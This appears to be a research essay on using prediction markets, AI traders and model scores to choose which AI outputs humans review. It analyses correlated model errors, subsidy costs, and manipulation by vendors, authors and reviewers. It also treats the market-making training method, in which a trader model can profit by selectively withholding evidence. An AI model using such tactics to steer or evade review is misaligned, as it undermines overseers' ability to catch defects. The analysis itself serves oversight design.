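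Jurors can't judge all of this, so the design must handle contracts that never settle. For the originality markets, Yeung and colleagues propose that each dollar a trader deposits buys one token for every repository. If jurors assess *s* repositories, the tokens for those pay 1/*s* dollars each and the others pay nothing, so a full set is always worth $1. The trader then bets each token on how original its repository is. With 98 repositories and ten assessments, each dollar puts 10 cents at stake on every assessed repository, although the trader deposited only about one cent per repository. This has the same effect as multiplying payouts by 98 ÷ 10, the correction for random audits.

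A review sponsor could copy this to reduce the deposits traders need. If bets settle on exactly 100 of 10,000 outputs, drawn at random after trading closes, a trader could stake $1 on each output with a $100 deposit instead of $10,000.

Participation was low. Partway through the round, the organizers reported $1,500 in trades and about 500 evaluations from 50 people. At that point, raising one repository's share by one percentage point would have redirected $3,500, more than the value of all the trades.

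Jurors were hard to recruit as well. Niemerg launched the new voting app publicly in December 2025, and Buterin shared the announcement. About three months later, some 50 people had logged in and 20 had finished the process. Most of the data came from personal requests, and nearly all the judgments on dependencies came from sessions in which an organizer met with or called a project's maintainer. Niemerg concludes that motivation was a bigger obstacle than the app and suggests making participation a condition of receiving money. A company that already pays reviewers would find recruiting easier, but it would still have to stop them from rushing through audits of outputs that look fine.

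AI made the jurors' work more manageable. Maintainers had previously faced long lists of irrelevant packages. An AI agent removed more than half of 13,099 entries for about $10 to $15. Jurors praised the AI-written summaries of each project more than any other feature. For dependencies, the app fills in AI-suggested weights, and the maintainer corrects perhaps four to seven of them.

The same AI weights also set the market's opening prices, so if maintainers leave most of the suggestions alone, those prices will look accurate whether or not the AI was right. At least one contestant, Anas in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, based an entry mainly on the suggested weights, expecting most jurors to change only a few. In a review market, reviewers should give their verdicts on random audits before they see the market price or a model's score. Otherwise the audits can't reveal mistakes that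 the model and the reviewers share.

*Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* describes another problem that arose in the round's modelling contest. One contestant spent three months reducing the total error in predicted shares from 0.43 to 0.26. On June 3, 2026, the organizers released the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 repositories. The contestant copied them, gave the other 48 repositories almost no weight, and reached first place with an error close to zero. This entry should do badly in the final ranking, for which the organizers held back other jury data. A sponsor can publish old verdicts to help forecasters learn, but it should pay them only for predicting new ones.

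### Predicting grants

In Gitcoin's earlier GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge, a contest with no market, modellers had 36 hours in early 2025 to predict how $1.5 million in grants would be divided. Gitcoin's *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* scores the 11 entries by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual funding. Gasquez won with 0.016, the next two entries scored 0.0173 and 0.018, and the worst scored 0.034. Random guessing would score roughly 0.04, according to the technical head of the company that hosted the contest.

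Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat. The winning models relied on features such as how many people had donated to a project in past rounds and how much each gave. A better baseline would be to assume that each project gets the same share as in the last round, but the retrospective doesn't report that comparison. Contestants also predicted what a funding round would give each project, which may differ from what an expert would think it deserved. The contest shows that models can predict a group's decisions from good records, which a review queue would provide.

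*Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* describes a related trial that did use markets. People bet on which projects would be in the top or bottom 10% of a grant round for Filecoin, a data-storage network. Where prices in the top-10% market clearly favored an outcome, they were right twice and wrong twice. Many prices didn't change even after the results were public, so traders were ignoring free profits. About three times as many people traded on the top projects as on the bottom ones, which is discouraging for triage because it depends on traders looking for the worst items.

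### Spam on r/ethtrader

The oldest of these experiments used bets to remove bad posts. In a reply to Buterin's *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs*, a reader described running his scheme on r/ethtrader, a Reddit forum for people who trade Ethereum's currency. When bets turned a post's market to "rejected", a one-hour countdown began, and the post was removed unless someone turned the market back in time.

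The operator gave no figures on use or accuracy, but predicted that most rejected posts would be plain spam that nobody would bet money to defend. The person who opened the market would then win nothing and still pay transaction fees. The operator suggested a pool of money to cover those fees.

With a subsidized market maker, traders could profit from reporting even undisputed defects. But the sponsor would pay its highest rewards for defects that a cheap automatic check could have found. That is another reason to run such checks before trading opens, though doing so would leave traders with the defects that take the most work to find.

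## Can AI traders supply cheap and independent information?

A language model can examine an output for cents, so AI traders could make it affordable to run a market on every output. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 Polymarket questions in five multi-agent arrangements, at 10 to 36 cents per question. At those prices, forecasts on all 10,000 outputs would cost $1,000 to $3,600, as much as 20 to 72 human reviews. Examining a code change would probably cost more, because an agent has to read files and run tests, but it would still cost far less than a human review.

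However, none of the five arrangements beat Polymarket's own price, so cheap forecasts don't necessarily add information. Ten cheap traders also provide little more information than one if they all miss the same defects.

### Correlated errors

Suppose *n* traders make errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two traders have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

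σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] ÷ *n*.

If the errors were independent, it would be σ² ÷ *n*. The number of independent traders whose average would be equally reliable is therefore

*n*_eff = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

Ten traders with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Recruiting more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 2 here.

The formula describes a simple average, which a market price only resembles. For triage, how often traders miss the same defect is more useful. Suppose each trader misses 30% of defects. If the misses are independent, a second trader catches 70% of the defects the first one missed. That share falls to 35% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, and to 21% if the correlation is 0.7.

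*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes an LMSR market whose traders were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and each had one true and one false answer. Ten agents traded for three rounds in random order. Each agent saw the current price and bought its preferred answer if its stated confidence in that answer exceeded the price, spending a share of its money equal to the difference. The agents started with $100 each and carried their gains and losses through all 50 questions in a trial, so accurate agents could bet more later.

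The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten agents provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. The market was right 67.6% of the time, while one agent working alone was right 70.2% of the time. That difference is within the margin of error, but trading didn't help much. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% in markets with 5 to 40 agents. These results are what one would expect from copies of one model that see the same question and have no private information.

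Begin and colleagues attribute the correlation between copies of a model to preference optimization, a training step that makes a model more likely to give the answers that raters prefer. They compared another model, Tulu 3, before and after this step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the large one. But the large model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so a sponsor is unlikely to want the earlier, less correlated version.

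### Current models

Newer and better models also make similar mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two AI responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than the average single model. On a second set of questions, which covered safety, average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

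Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the labels. If 2% of the labels were wrong, models that otherwise made independent errors 6% of the time would still show a correlation of about 0.2. Hossain and colleagues report a check for label errors, but it used smaller models, which make so many mistakes that a few bad labels have little effect. A review market has the same problem, because one wrong verdict makes all the good traders look wrong together.

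The cause of the similarity is also unclear. When Hossain and colleagues gave three small models a different kind of preference training, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This suggests that preference training may not explain why the leading models make similar errors, but it doesn't refute the Tulu result, because the training run was short and the experiment compared different models as well as different prompts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 349 models from one leaderboard and 71 from another, found that more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers.

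*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.77 among the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human crowds. I would be cautious about that comparison, because forecasters surprised by the same outcome all miss in the same direction. For example, two traders who report 5% for every output have perfectly correlated errors, even if 5% is the best estimate anyone could make.

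A majority vote can reject a correct answer that some of the models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. A market could do better than a vote if the models with the correct answer bet more than the others, but this requires models to be more confident when they are right.

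### Do models know when they are right?

The Llama traders did not. They usually stated 90% to 100% confidence, although a single agent was right only about 70% of the time.

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested whether betting reveals how confident a model is. Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, and three others predicted which answers would be right. In half the runs, the predictors answered only yes or no. In the other half, they also staked up to 100,000 units of a made-up currency on each prediction. They started with 1,000,000 units and saw their balance after each of four rounds.

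Accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.089). But large bets were right more often than small ones. Of the 170 bets of 40,000 or more, 168 were right, compared with 74% of bets of up to 1,000.

This doesn't show that betting works better than asking for a probability, because the predictors in the yes-or-no runs gave no measure of confidence. The average bankroll also grew nearly sevenfold while accuracy rose from 75% to 87%, so large bets may have done well partly because the predictors could afford more of them in later rounds. The simple strategy of always predicting each model's more common result would have been right 86% of the time.

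Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, asked six models to predict their own success on 93 programming tasks before attempting them. They turned each prediction into a bid, the lowest payment at which the model would expect to break even:

bid = [computing cost + $2 × (1 − *p*)] ÷ *p*

Here *p* is the model's stated chance of success and $2 is the penalty for failing. Each model bid alone against a random limit between zero and $1, and won the task if its bid was below the limit. The table shows three models that solved the same share of tasks.

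| Model | Average stated chance | Tasks solved | Auctions won | Profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | $0.303 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | $0.080 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | $0.006 |

The formula explains most of the gap. Ignoring computing costs, a stated chance of 92.9% gives a bid of about 15 cents, which is below the limit 85% of the time. A stated chance of 63.2% gives a bid of $1.16, above any possible limit. The models' estimates of their own costs were also inaccurate. Gemini's estimate was about 1,800 tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) per task, but it used about 56,000. An AI trader that made this mistake in a review market would take on many looks that cost more than they earn.

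Fradkin and Krishnan then gave each model a summary of its record on the other tasks. Across the six models, the average stated chance of success rose to within two points of the actual success rate. But the forecasts were still slightly worse than repeating the average success rate for every task, so they gave little indication of which tasks the models would fail. This is a more serious problem for triage than an inaccurate average, because triage depends on telling outputs apart. A trader in a review market has an easier job in one respect, since it can inspect and run finished work instead of predicting its own success.

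In a further experiment, the six models bid for 50 tasks and solved 29 of them. GPT-5.2 alone solved 24. When Fradkin and Krishnan ran the market again, the models solved 23. The same six models solved 27 when a central model assigned the tasks. The two runs of the market differed by six tasks, more than any gap between two different methods, so the experiment can't show which method is best.

A model can also make a good estimate and bet badly on it. In a preliminary test, *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecaster fixed and changed only the rules for choosing and sizing bets, which made a material difference. A sponsor can avoid bad betting by asking each model for a probability, correcting it for the model's past overconfidence, and having software place the matching LMSR trade.

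### Traders with different information

AI traders can combine what they know when each knows something different. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave three AI traders private clues about a yes-or-no question and had them trade in an LMSR market. The clues together always determined the answer. In the easiest version, each trader held one clue and the answer was yes if at least two of the three clues were positive. In the hardest, each trader saw two clues and the answer was yes only if exactly two were positive, so traders had to infer what the others had seen from their trades.

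Across 1,772 markets, the median closing price of the correct answer was almost $1 in the two easiest versions, 73 cents in the third and 50 cents in the hardest. A minority of markets closed with a high price on the wrong answer. In April 2026 Galanis repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better on the three easier versions. On the hardest, the main change was that fewer markets closed with a high price on the wrong answer and more closed near 50 cents. Longer trading and public comments made no detectable difference.

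Evidence about AI outputs probably resembles the easier versions. A failing test, a customer complaint and a recent change in requirements each raise the risk of a defect on their own, so a trader can act on one without inferring what other traders know from their trades. But a sponsor that holds all three can give them to one model. It needs a market only when the evidence belongs to people or companies that won't share it.

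### Market making as a training method

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) borrows the idea of a market to train a model, without bettors or money. For a question such as whether a code change is defective, the procedure would be:

1. A market-maker model predicts what a human will conclude.
2. A trader model presents the argument or evidence that will change this prediction most.
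3. The market maker predicts again, and the two models repeat the process until the prediction stops moving.
4. The human gives a final opinion after seeing all the arguments.

Training rewards the market maker for predicting, at each step, the human's final opinion, and rewards the trader for moving that prediction. Developers then discard the trader and use the market maker alone. In theory, the market maker has learned to account for every argument in advance, so its first prediction matches what a fully informed reviewer would think.

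The trader must care only about its current move, because if it planned ahead, it could present evidence for each side in turn and collect a reward every time the prediction swung back. The reward also doesn't depend directly on truth. An LMSR trader profits when a verdict confirms her correction, but this trader profits from any argument that moves the prediction. Hubinger relies on later arguments to expose false ones, which fails if the human finds the false argument more convincing.

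The method can also fail when the human would recognize the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, extend it beyond yes-or-no questions and describe a case that could easily arise in code review. If a trader finds a real defect, but another trader can easily produce a plausible rebuttal that takes an expensive test to answer, the first trader does better by not reporting the defect.

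In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a simplified version with no human and no training. One model played both roles for up to ten rounds, stopping early if three consecutive predictions were within 20 percentage points of each other. The tasks covered common misconceptions, everyday dilemmas, common-sense reasoning, moral intuitions and justice.

The Qwen models' final answers were more accurate than their first answers by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the task. For the GPT and Llama models, the average change ranged from a loss of one point to a gain of five. Two of the five GPT models did worse on four of the five tasks. Part of the improvement may come from giving a model several attempts, since Gho and colleagues don't report what happens when it reconsiders its answer without a trader. Their method also relies on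 one model to notice the kinds of errors it tends to miss.

### What it means to pay a model

A language model can't spend money, so a sponsor has to decide what a payment to one should do.

A trader's payout can serve as a training reward, which makes profitable behavior more likely in future. In the wagering mechanism described earlier, Luo and colleagues let their agents learn from payouts how much to stake. Such rewards cost only the computing and the verdicts. However, the sponsor must be able to train the model, and could then train it with a proper scoring rule instead of running a market.

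A market can also add each trader's payments to a running bankroll, which gives successful traders more influence over later prices. Suppose two traders have $100 each, and the first believes an output has a 20% chance of being defective while the second believes 5%. Each divides its whole bankroll between "defective" and "sound" in proportion to its belief. If they trade only with each other, the price settles at 12.5%. If the output is defective, the first trader ends up with $160 and the second with $40, so the first has four times as much influence on later prices. This method works even if neither model is motivated by money, but it doesn't correct for copies of the same model. Ten copies of an accurate model would all build up large bankrolls and then dominate prices, including on outputs where they share a blind spot.

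Finally, the money can go to the model's owner, who chooses the model, pays for its computing and decides which tools to give it. Fradkin and Krishnan propose this for future markets, though in their experiment the operator paid all the costs. Paying owners gives them a reason to look for different evidence, because a copy that trades after the price has been corrected earns nothing. But if the sponsor owns all the traders, the subsidy only moves money between its own accounts.

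### Which differences help

The table shows how some differences between models affect the correlation of their errors. The first two rows come from Begin and colleagues and the last two from Hossain and colleagues, who used different questions.

| Comparison | Correlation in the first case | Correlation in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model, or small models from different families | 0.68 | 0.40 |
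| Copies with the same instructions, or with roles such as "skeptic" | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Two Gemini models, or leading models from different companies | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Leading models from different companies, or a leading model and a small open one | 0.42 | 0.07 |

Buying from several leading companies may therefore add little. Small models are more independent, but largely because they make many mistakes of their own. Adding five small models to six leading ones increased the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of a majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 scored 93.3% without the small models.

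Letting agents confer could reduce whatever independence they have. In the Polymarket test, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov found an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.159 for agents that worked separately, 0.170 after a debate and 0.181 when the agents had to reach a consensus. With 100 questions, these differences could be due to chance.

Giving traders tools or private context looks more promising than using a different model. In *MarketBench*, GPT-5.2 solved 37 of 50 tasks when it could run tests and revise its work, but only 24 in a simpler setup without those tools. That experiment measured programming, not review, but a trader that runs the code also gets evidence it couldn't get by reading. Private context had a large effect in the wagering experiment, where one copy of a medical model had an abstract that the others lacked.

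People can add context that no model has, such as a bug they ran into last week. To learn where such help is most needed, a sponsor should look at the defects that every AI trader missed. Reviews of high-priced outputs will reveal few of these, because a price is usually high only if at least one trader raised it. Random audits will reveal them, but in the running example 100 audits find only about four defects, so the sponsor would need to run audits for many periods to measure how often its traders miss the same defects.

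## Can traders, authors or reviewers distort the ranking?

Some people gain more from changing the review queue than from betting accurately. An AI vendor may want reviewers to skip its work, an author may profit from a defect she created, and a reviewer may bet on a verdict she will give.

### Outside manipulators

The usual defense of markets is that a manipulator loses money to anyone who corrects her. Suppose a model gives an output a 30% risk of being defective, *b* is $1, and the vendor pushes the price down to 2%. Before the push, a trader who discovered the verdict could expect to make 61 cents. Now she can expect $1.19, and the vendor pays the difference. A check that costs $1 has therefore become worthwhile. Hanson and Oprea (2009) formalize this argument in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*. In their model, traders don't know what price the manipulator wants. Greater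 uncertainty about that price can make market prices more accurate on average, because it raises the rewards for becoming informed.

Early laboratory results supported this view. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in which some traders earned a bonus for a high median price. The other traders knew which way these traders would push the price and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment that paid some traders to influence outsiders who were forecasting from the prices. These traders tried to move prices, but the outsiders' forecasts were no less accurate.

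Deck and colleagues then tested manipulators who each knew the true outcome and held a third of the money in the market. The manipulators earned nothing from trading and were paid only according to how much outside forecasters invested in the wrong outcome. Without manipulators, average prices had a correlation of 0.69 or 0.59 with the best forecast from all the traders' information. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. This was only one session of 20 rounds, but it shows that the usual defense can fail against a manipulator who has enough money and doesn't mind losing it. The unfilled offers to buy and sell remained informative, but an LMSR market has no such offers.

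The largest test took place on Manifold, a play-money site where, at the time, users could turn winnings into charitable donations. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. They raised prices by five percentage points in one group, lowered them by five in another, and left the third alone. They chose only markets where moving the price this far would cost $2 or less.

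The bets opened a gap of about 10 points between the first two groups. It was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. How far prices returned toward their old level in the first week depended on the market:

| Type of market | Share of the gap that closed in a week |
|---|---|
| Fewer traders than the median | 17% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% |
| No trades in the previous day | 19% |
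| Some trades in the previous day | 51% |
| Question not on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 23% |
| Question also on Metaculus | 47% |

Only the difference between markets with and without recent trades is statistically significant at the 5% level. A follow-up on 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars gave similar results. Rasooly and Rozzi moved the prices in these markets by four points for an average of $15.72 per market, and the effect was still visible six days later.

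These results are more worrying for a review market than the laboratory failures, because every market in the main experiment had at least ten traders. Most contracts on AI outputs would have fewer, and they might close within days, before much of the distortion had faded. Traders also learn from prices. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, a price didn't recover at all when traders fully adopted it as their own belief. Someone who sees an obscure code change at 12% instead of 7% has little reason to think anything is wrong.

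A crude attack would be easier to undo. Suppose an attacker wants to fill the 400 places for high-priced outputs with harmless work. She picks 400 outputs to which the model gives a 2.2% risk and pushes all their prices to 35%. This would cost her only about $135 on average, but a program that traded on the model's estimates could expect to make the same $135 by pushing the prices back. The sponsor should run such a program and display the model's estimate beside each price, which would give traders an outside reference like the one Metaculus provided. Neither measure would help where the model's estimate is wrong and the manipulator keeps the price close to it.

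Competition from even one other trader can reduce manipulation. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* reports experiments in which traders knew how many black balls two urns contained, and a computer used their prices to choose an urn. The traders had no stake in the choice itself, but they had the incentive described earlier to steer it toward the market where they could earn more. When traders were alone, the worse urn ended with the higher price in about 22% of cases, compared with 17% to 19% when prices didn't affect the choice. Choosing partly at random did not reduce this, so traders may not respond to random audits as theory predicts. The experimenters found no manipulation when a second trader was present. Many AI outputs would attract only one trader, which is another reason for the sponsor to run a program that trades on all of them.

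Traders can also bluff by moving a price the wrong way and profiting when others follow. Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for this in laboratory markets with a market scoring rule. Theory predicts more bluffing when traders' pieces of information are most useful in combination, but they did not find this increase. Markets were more accurate when traders took turns in a fixed order than when anyone could trade at any time. A sponsor could easily impose a fixed order on AI traders.

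In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that managers who merely suspected manipulation made too little use of prices and chose worse policies as a result. In a review market, software would build the queue, but reviewers who distrusted the queue might rush through the outputs in it. Publishing the results of random audits would let reviewers check whether the prices are reliable.

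### Authors who bet against their own work

An author can profit from the subsidy by deliberately submitting defective output and betting against it. With a 5% seed and *b* at $1, a contractor that submitted 1,000 bad answers and bet against all of them could collect about $3.00 on each, or $3,000. That is more than the $1,985 the sponsor would expect to pay for all 10,000 verdicts in the running example.

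Buterin ruled out outside money for this reason. In *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs*, he adds a way for bettors to fund a market maker themselves. Early bets would pay slightly worse than even odds, and the difference would provide the market maker's starting money. Someone who secretly took both sides would lose that difference. But the method needs bettors on both sides, and few AI outputs would attract them.

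A sponsor that pays a subsidy can forbid authors to bet that their own outputs are defective. The ban should cover everyone who shares the author's profits, including other models from the same vendor. A company can enforce the ban fairly well if each trading account belongs to a known employee, although a friend could still place the bet for the author. On a public platform, an author could evade it by opening a second account.

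The ban also excludes an honest author who finds a mistake in her own work. The sponsor can let her send that work to review without paying her for doing so.

A large enough deposit makes cheating unprofitable even when the sponsor can't identify the cheater. The $0.50 bet that Buterin suggested for forum authors could become a refundable deposit, which the author loses only if a reviewer finds the output defective. But an author whose secret account made $3.00 from the subsidy would still be $2.50 ahead after losing a $0.50 deposit. With a $3.50 deposit, she would lose $0.50 overall.

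The deposit has to exceed the market maker's maximum loss on a defective output. At a 30% seed that loss is only $1.20, so riskier outputs need smaller deposits. If 5% of an honest author's outputs were defective and reviewers checked them all, she would still lose an average of 17.5 cents per output with a $3.50 deposit. A vendor might accept that, but a company that charged its employees for honest mistakes would encourage them to avoid difficult work.

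The sponsor also has to scale deposits the way it scales payouts from random audits. Suppose the author pushes the price of her defective output from 5% to 14%, just below the cutoff for certain review. The output then has a 1 in 96 chance of being audited, and the sponsor multiplies her winnings by 96 if it is, so she expects to make $1.03. An ordinary $3.50 deposit would cost her less than 4 cents on average, because she would nearly always get it back. To stop her, the sponsor would have to multiply the forfeited deposit by 96 as well, to $336. It could collect that from a vendor with a large account but hardly from an individual, so a ban is more practical for employees.

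An author may also want to hide a defect by betting that her output is sound. Pushing the price from 30% to 2% costs her $2.71 on average if the sponsor scales payouts, and about 3 cents if it doesn't. Even $2.71 may seem cheap if she fears a bad review. She might also make this bet sincerely because she is too optimistic, as Google's employees were. I think a company should keep authors out of the markets on their own work.

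### Reviewers who can trade

A reviewer who can trade can bet on a verdict and then give that verdict herself. Suppose she buys contracts that pay if a sound output is judged defective, and keeps buying until the price rises from 5 to 50 cents. With *b* at $1, she gets 2.94 contracts for 64 cents. If a random audit then assigns her the output, and the sponsor multiplies traders' gains and losses by 96, she makes $221 by calling it defective and loses $62 by calling it sound. The scaling keeps traders honest, but it also increases what a reviewer can gain from a dishonest verdict.

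Buterin warned that a single judge could trade on inside knowledge in this way, and preferred a panel whose members would find it hard to coordinate. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, work out how to pay such a panel when its members, called arbiters, may hold bets. Their design has three safeguards:

- Each contract pays the fraction of arbiters who vote yes, so no single vote decides the whole payout.
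- The organizers assign arbiters only after trading closes, so an arbiter can't target a market she knows she will judge.
- Traders pay a fee, which funds a peer-prediction payment that rewards arbiters for honest votes.

With three reviewers, the first safeguard would reduce the value of the false vote in the example from $283 to $94. The payment for honesty has to outweigh what remains. Let *M* be the total that traders could lose, *B* the most that any arbiter has at stake, *f* the fee rate, and δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how strongly one arbiter's opinion predicts another's. If people can trade repeatedly, the fees are sufficient when

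*fM* ≥ 2*B*(1 + *f*) ÷ (*f*δ).

The number of arbiters doesn't appear in the formula because adding arbiters reduces each one's influence on the payout and each one's share of the fees.

A fee of between 4% and 5% is enough for a clear question (δ = 1) on which no arbiter has more than 0.1% of the money at stake. But if an output attracts three equal traders and one of them becomes an arbiter, she holds a third of the stakes, and the fee would have to be about 120%. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that niche markets are vulnerable because one person can make up so much of the trade. Even a sufficient fee doesn't guarantee honesty, because it makes honest voting the best choice only for an arbiter who expects the others to vote honestly.

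A company has a simpler remedy, because it already pays its reviewers and doesn't need them as traders. It can bar them from trading and assign them to outputs after trading closes. A reviewer could still cooperate with a trader. Giving every audited output a panel of three would raise the cost per audit from $50 to $150, while a second review of ten of the 100 audits, chosen at random, would add only $500 in total. If the second reviewer always exposed a false verdict, the $283 gain would tempt only someone who expected to lose less than $2,830 if caught, and losing a job would usually cost more than that.

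### When the verdict is wrong

Traders earn money by predicting the reviewer's verdict, even when they know she is wrong. Suppose output A has a 40% chance of a security flaw, but the reviewer spots only a quarter of such flaws. Output B has a 15% chance of a formatting error, which she almost always spots. If she never flags sound work, A's price should be about 10% and B's about 14%, so she would check B first. A trader who raised A's price to 40% would expect to lose money.

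These prices correctly predict what this reviewer would find, but they mislead the sponsor because they don't show what a different reviewer could find. A security specialist who catches 90% of such flaws would find one in A 36% of the time. The sponsor could discover such gaps by making a few of the random audits much more thorough and by comparing old verdicts with later failures. If ten of the 100 audits cost $500 each instead of $50, the extra cost would be $4,500, or 90 ordinary reviews.

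Traders could also help the reviewer by showing her evidence, but they have reason to choose it selectively. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example in which a buyer thinks an event is 10% likely and a seller knows two relevant facts. The first fact raises the buyer's estimate to 40%, but the second puts the first in context and lowers the estimate to 20%. In code review, the first fact might be that a test fails, and the second that the test covers a feature the customer no longer wants.

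If the buyer pays for the improvement she expects in her logarithmic score, with *b* at $1, the first fact alone seems worth 31 cents to her. Both facts together seem worth only 4 cents, so the seller leaves out the second. Given both facts, the move from 10% to 40% that she paid for lowers her expected score by about 5 cents.

Their remedy is a recursive information market. The buyer sends a language model to read the sellers' offers and decide which to buy, so that she doesn't see information she hasn't paid for. Before deciding, the model can query the market for information about those offers. Another seller can then offer missing context, another model can inspect that offer in the same way, and so on to a fixed depth. This gives other sellers a reason to supply corrections the first seller left out.

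The buyer must be able to use all the information she bought when she makes her final decision. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh illustrate this with someone choosing a meal. One message says that legumes are toxic, another says that rice is unhealthy, and a third, offered as context for the first two, says that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer can use the third message only to choose which of the others to buy, she will eat the rice. If she can also use it to choose her meal, she will boil the legumes.

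They prove that, before knowing what sellers will offer, an ideal buyer expects to do at least as well with this method as with any other that follows the same rules on using unpurchased information. The proof doesn't guarantee that the buyer will make the best decision possible given everything the sellers know. It also assumes that sellers already have the information and can supply it cheaply. They have built a working server for such a market, but the paper reports no experiment on whether the market improves decisions.

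For information that is expensive to produce, they instead propose paying for each contribution according to how much it seems to have improved the decision once all the evidence is in. Under this method, as described earlier, a cheap rebuttal can keep a true finding from being reported. In their example, the finding would improve the decision by one unit, but defending it would cost 100. They hope to show that the resulting loss can never exceed the cost of defending the right answer, but have not proved it. A sponsor could reduce the problem by paying for the decisive test when a serious defect is in dispute.

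## How well can a model choose what humans should review?

A sponsor can have a model rank the outputs directly. Without a market, nobody can manipulate prices or profit by betting on a defect they planted. Authors may still learn to write outputs that fool the model, but they can't collect a subsidy for doing so.

### From a score to a review queue

Direct triage has five steps:

1. A model gives each output a score for how likely it is to be defective.
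2. The sponsor uses past verdicts to turn scores into probabilities. If reviewers found defects in 30% of past outputs that scored around 0.8, a new output with that score gets a 30% risk.
3. If some mistakes cost more than others, the sponsor multiplies each probability by the cost of the mistake.
4. Reviewers work down from the top of the list, and the sponsor keeps some reviews for random audits.
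5. The new verdicts update the conversion in step 2 and, if the sponsor trains its own model, the model too.

Step 2 doesn't change the order when all outputs are of one kind, but it can improve the ranking in a mixed queue. For example, if a score of 0.8 means a 10% risk for a customer answer and 0.6 means a 25% risk for a code change, calibrating each kind of work separately puts the code change first despite its lower score.

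Having a model score outputs is cheap. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured the price of short judgments by several models. JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities without writing text, cost about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, and GPT-6 Astra cost about $12. At those prices, scoring 10,000 outputs would cost 44 cents with JEV or $122 with GPT-6 Astra, which is less than the cost of three human reviews. Long code changes would cost more to score, especially if the model has to run the code.

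### Where the score comes from

The simplest signal is stated confidence, the probability a model gives that its own output is right. *MarketBench* showed on programming tasks that correcting a model's average overconfidence doesn't make it any better at telling which of its answers are wrong.

A sponsor can also ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement among its answers as a warning. Repeating an identical request may reveal little, since JEV gave the same verdict in all 96 repeats that Li and colleagues tried. Changing how the question is presented is more informative. When they swapped the order of two responses that JEV was comparing, it changed its choice on 46% of the pairs where its confidence had been below 60%, but on only 3 of the 1,293 pairs where its confidence had been at least 90%. Most of the unstable choices could therefore have been identified from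 JEV's original confidence.

Gemini 3.1 Pro often changed its choice when the order of the options was reversed, even when it had been confident. Averaging its answers over both orders made its confidence better at distinguishing its errors from its correct answers, raising the AUC from 0.817 to 0.905. But repeating a question can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time.

Another option is a judge model, which reads an output it didn't write and estimates the risk. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier for each of ten judge models to predict when its score would be close to a human expert's, using features of the text such as length, readability and topic. The combined scores of the judges predicted to be most reliable on each text agreed with human scores better than those of any single judge or fixed panel.

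Finally, a sponsor can train a classifier on its own past verdicts. The classifier might use the size of a code change, the files it modifies and its author's record, along with the other signals. The main obstacle is a shortage of known defects to train on. If 5% of outputs are defective, verdicts on 500 randomly chosen outputs will include only about 25 defects.

### Accepting some outputs and deferring the rest

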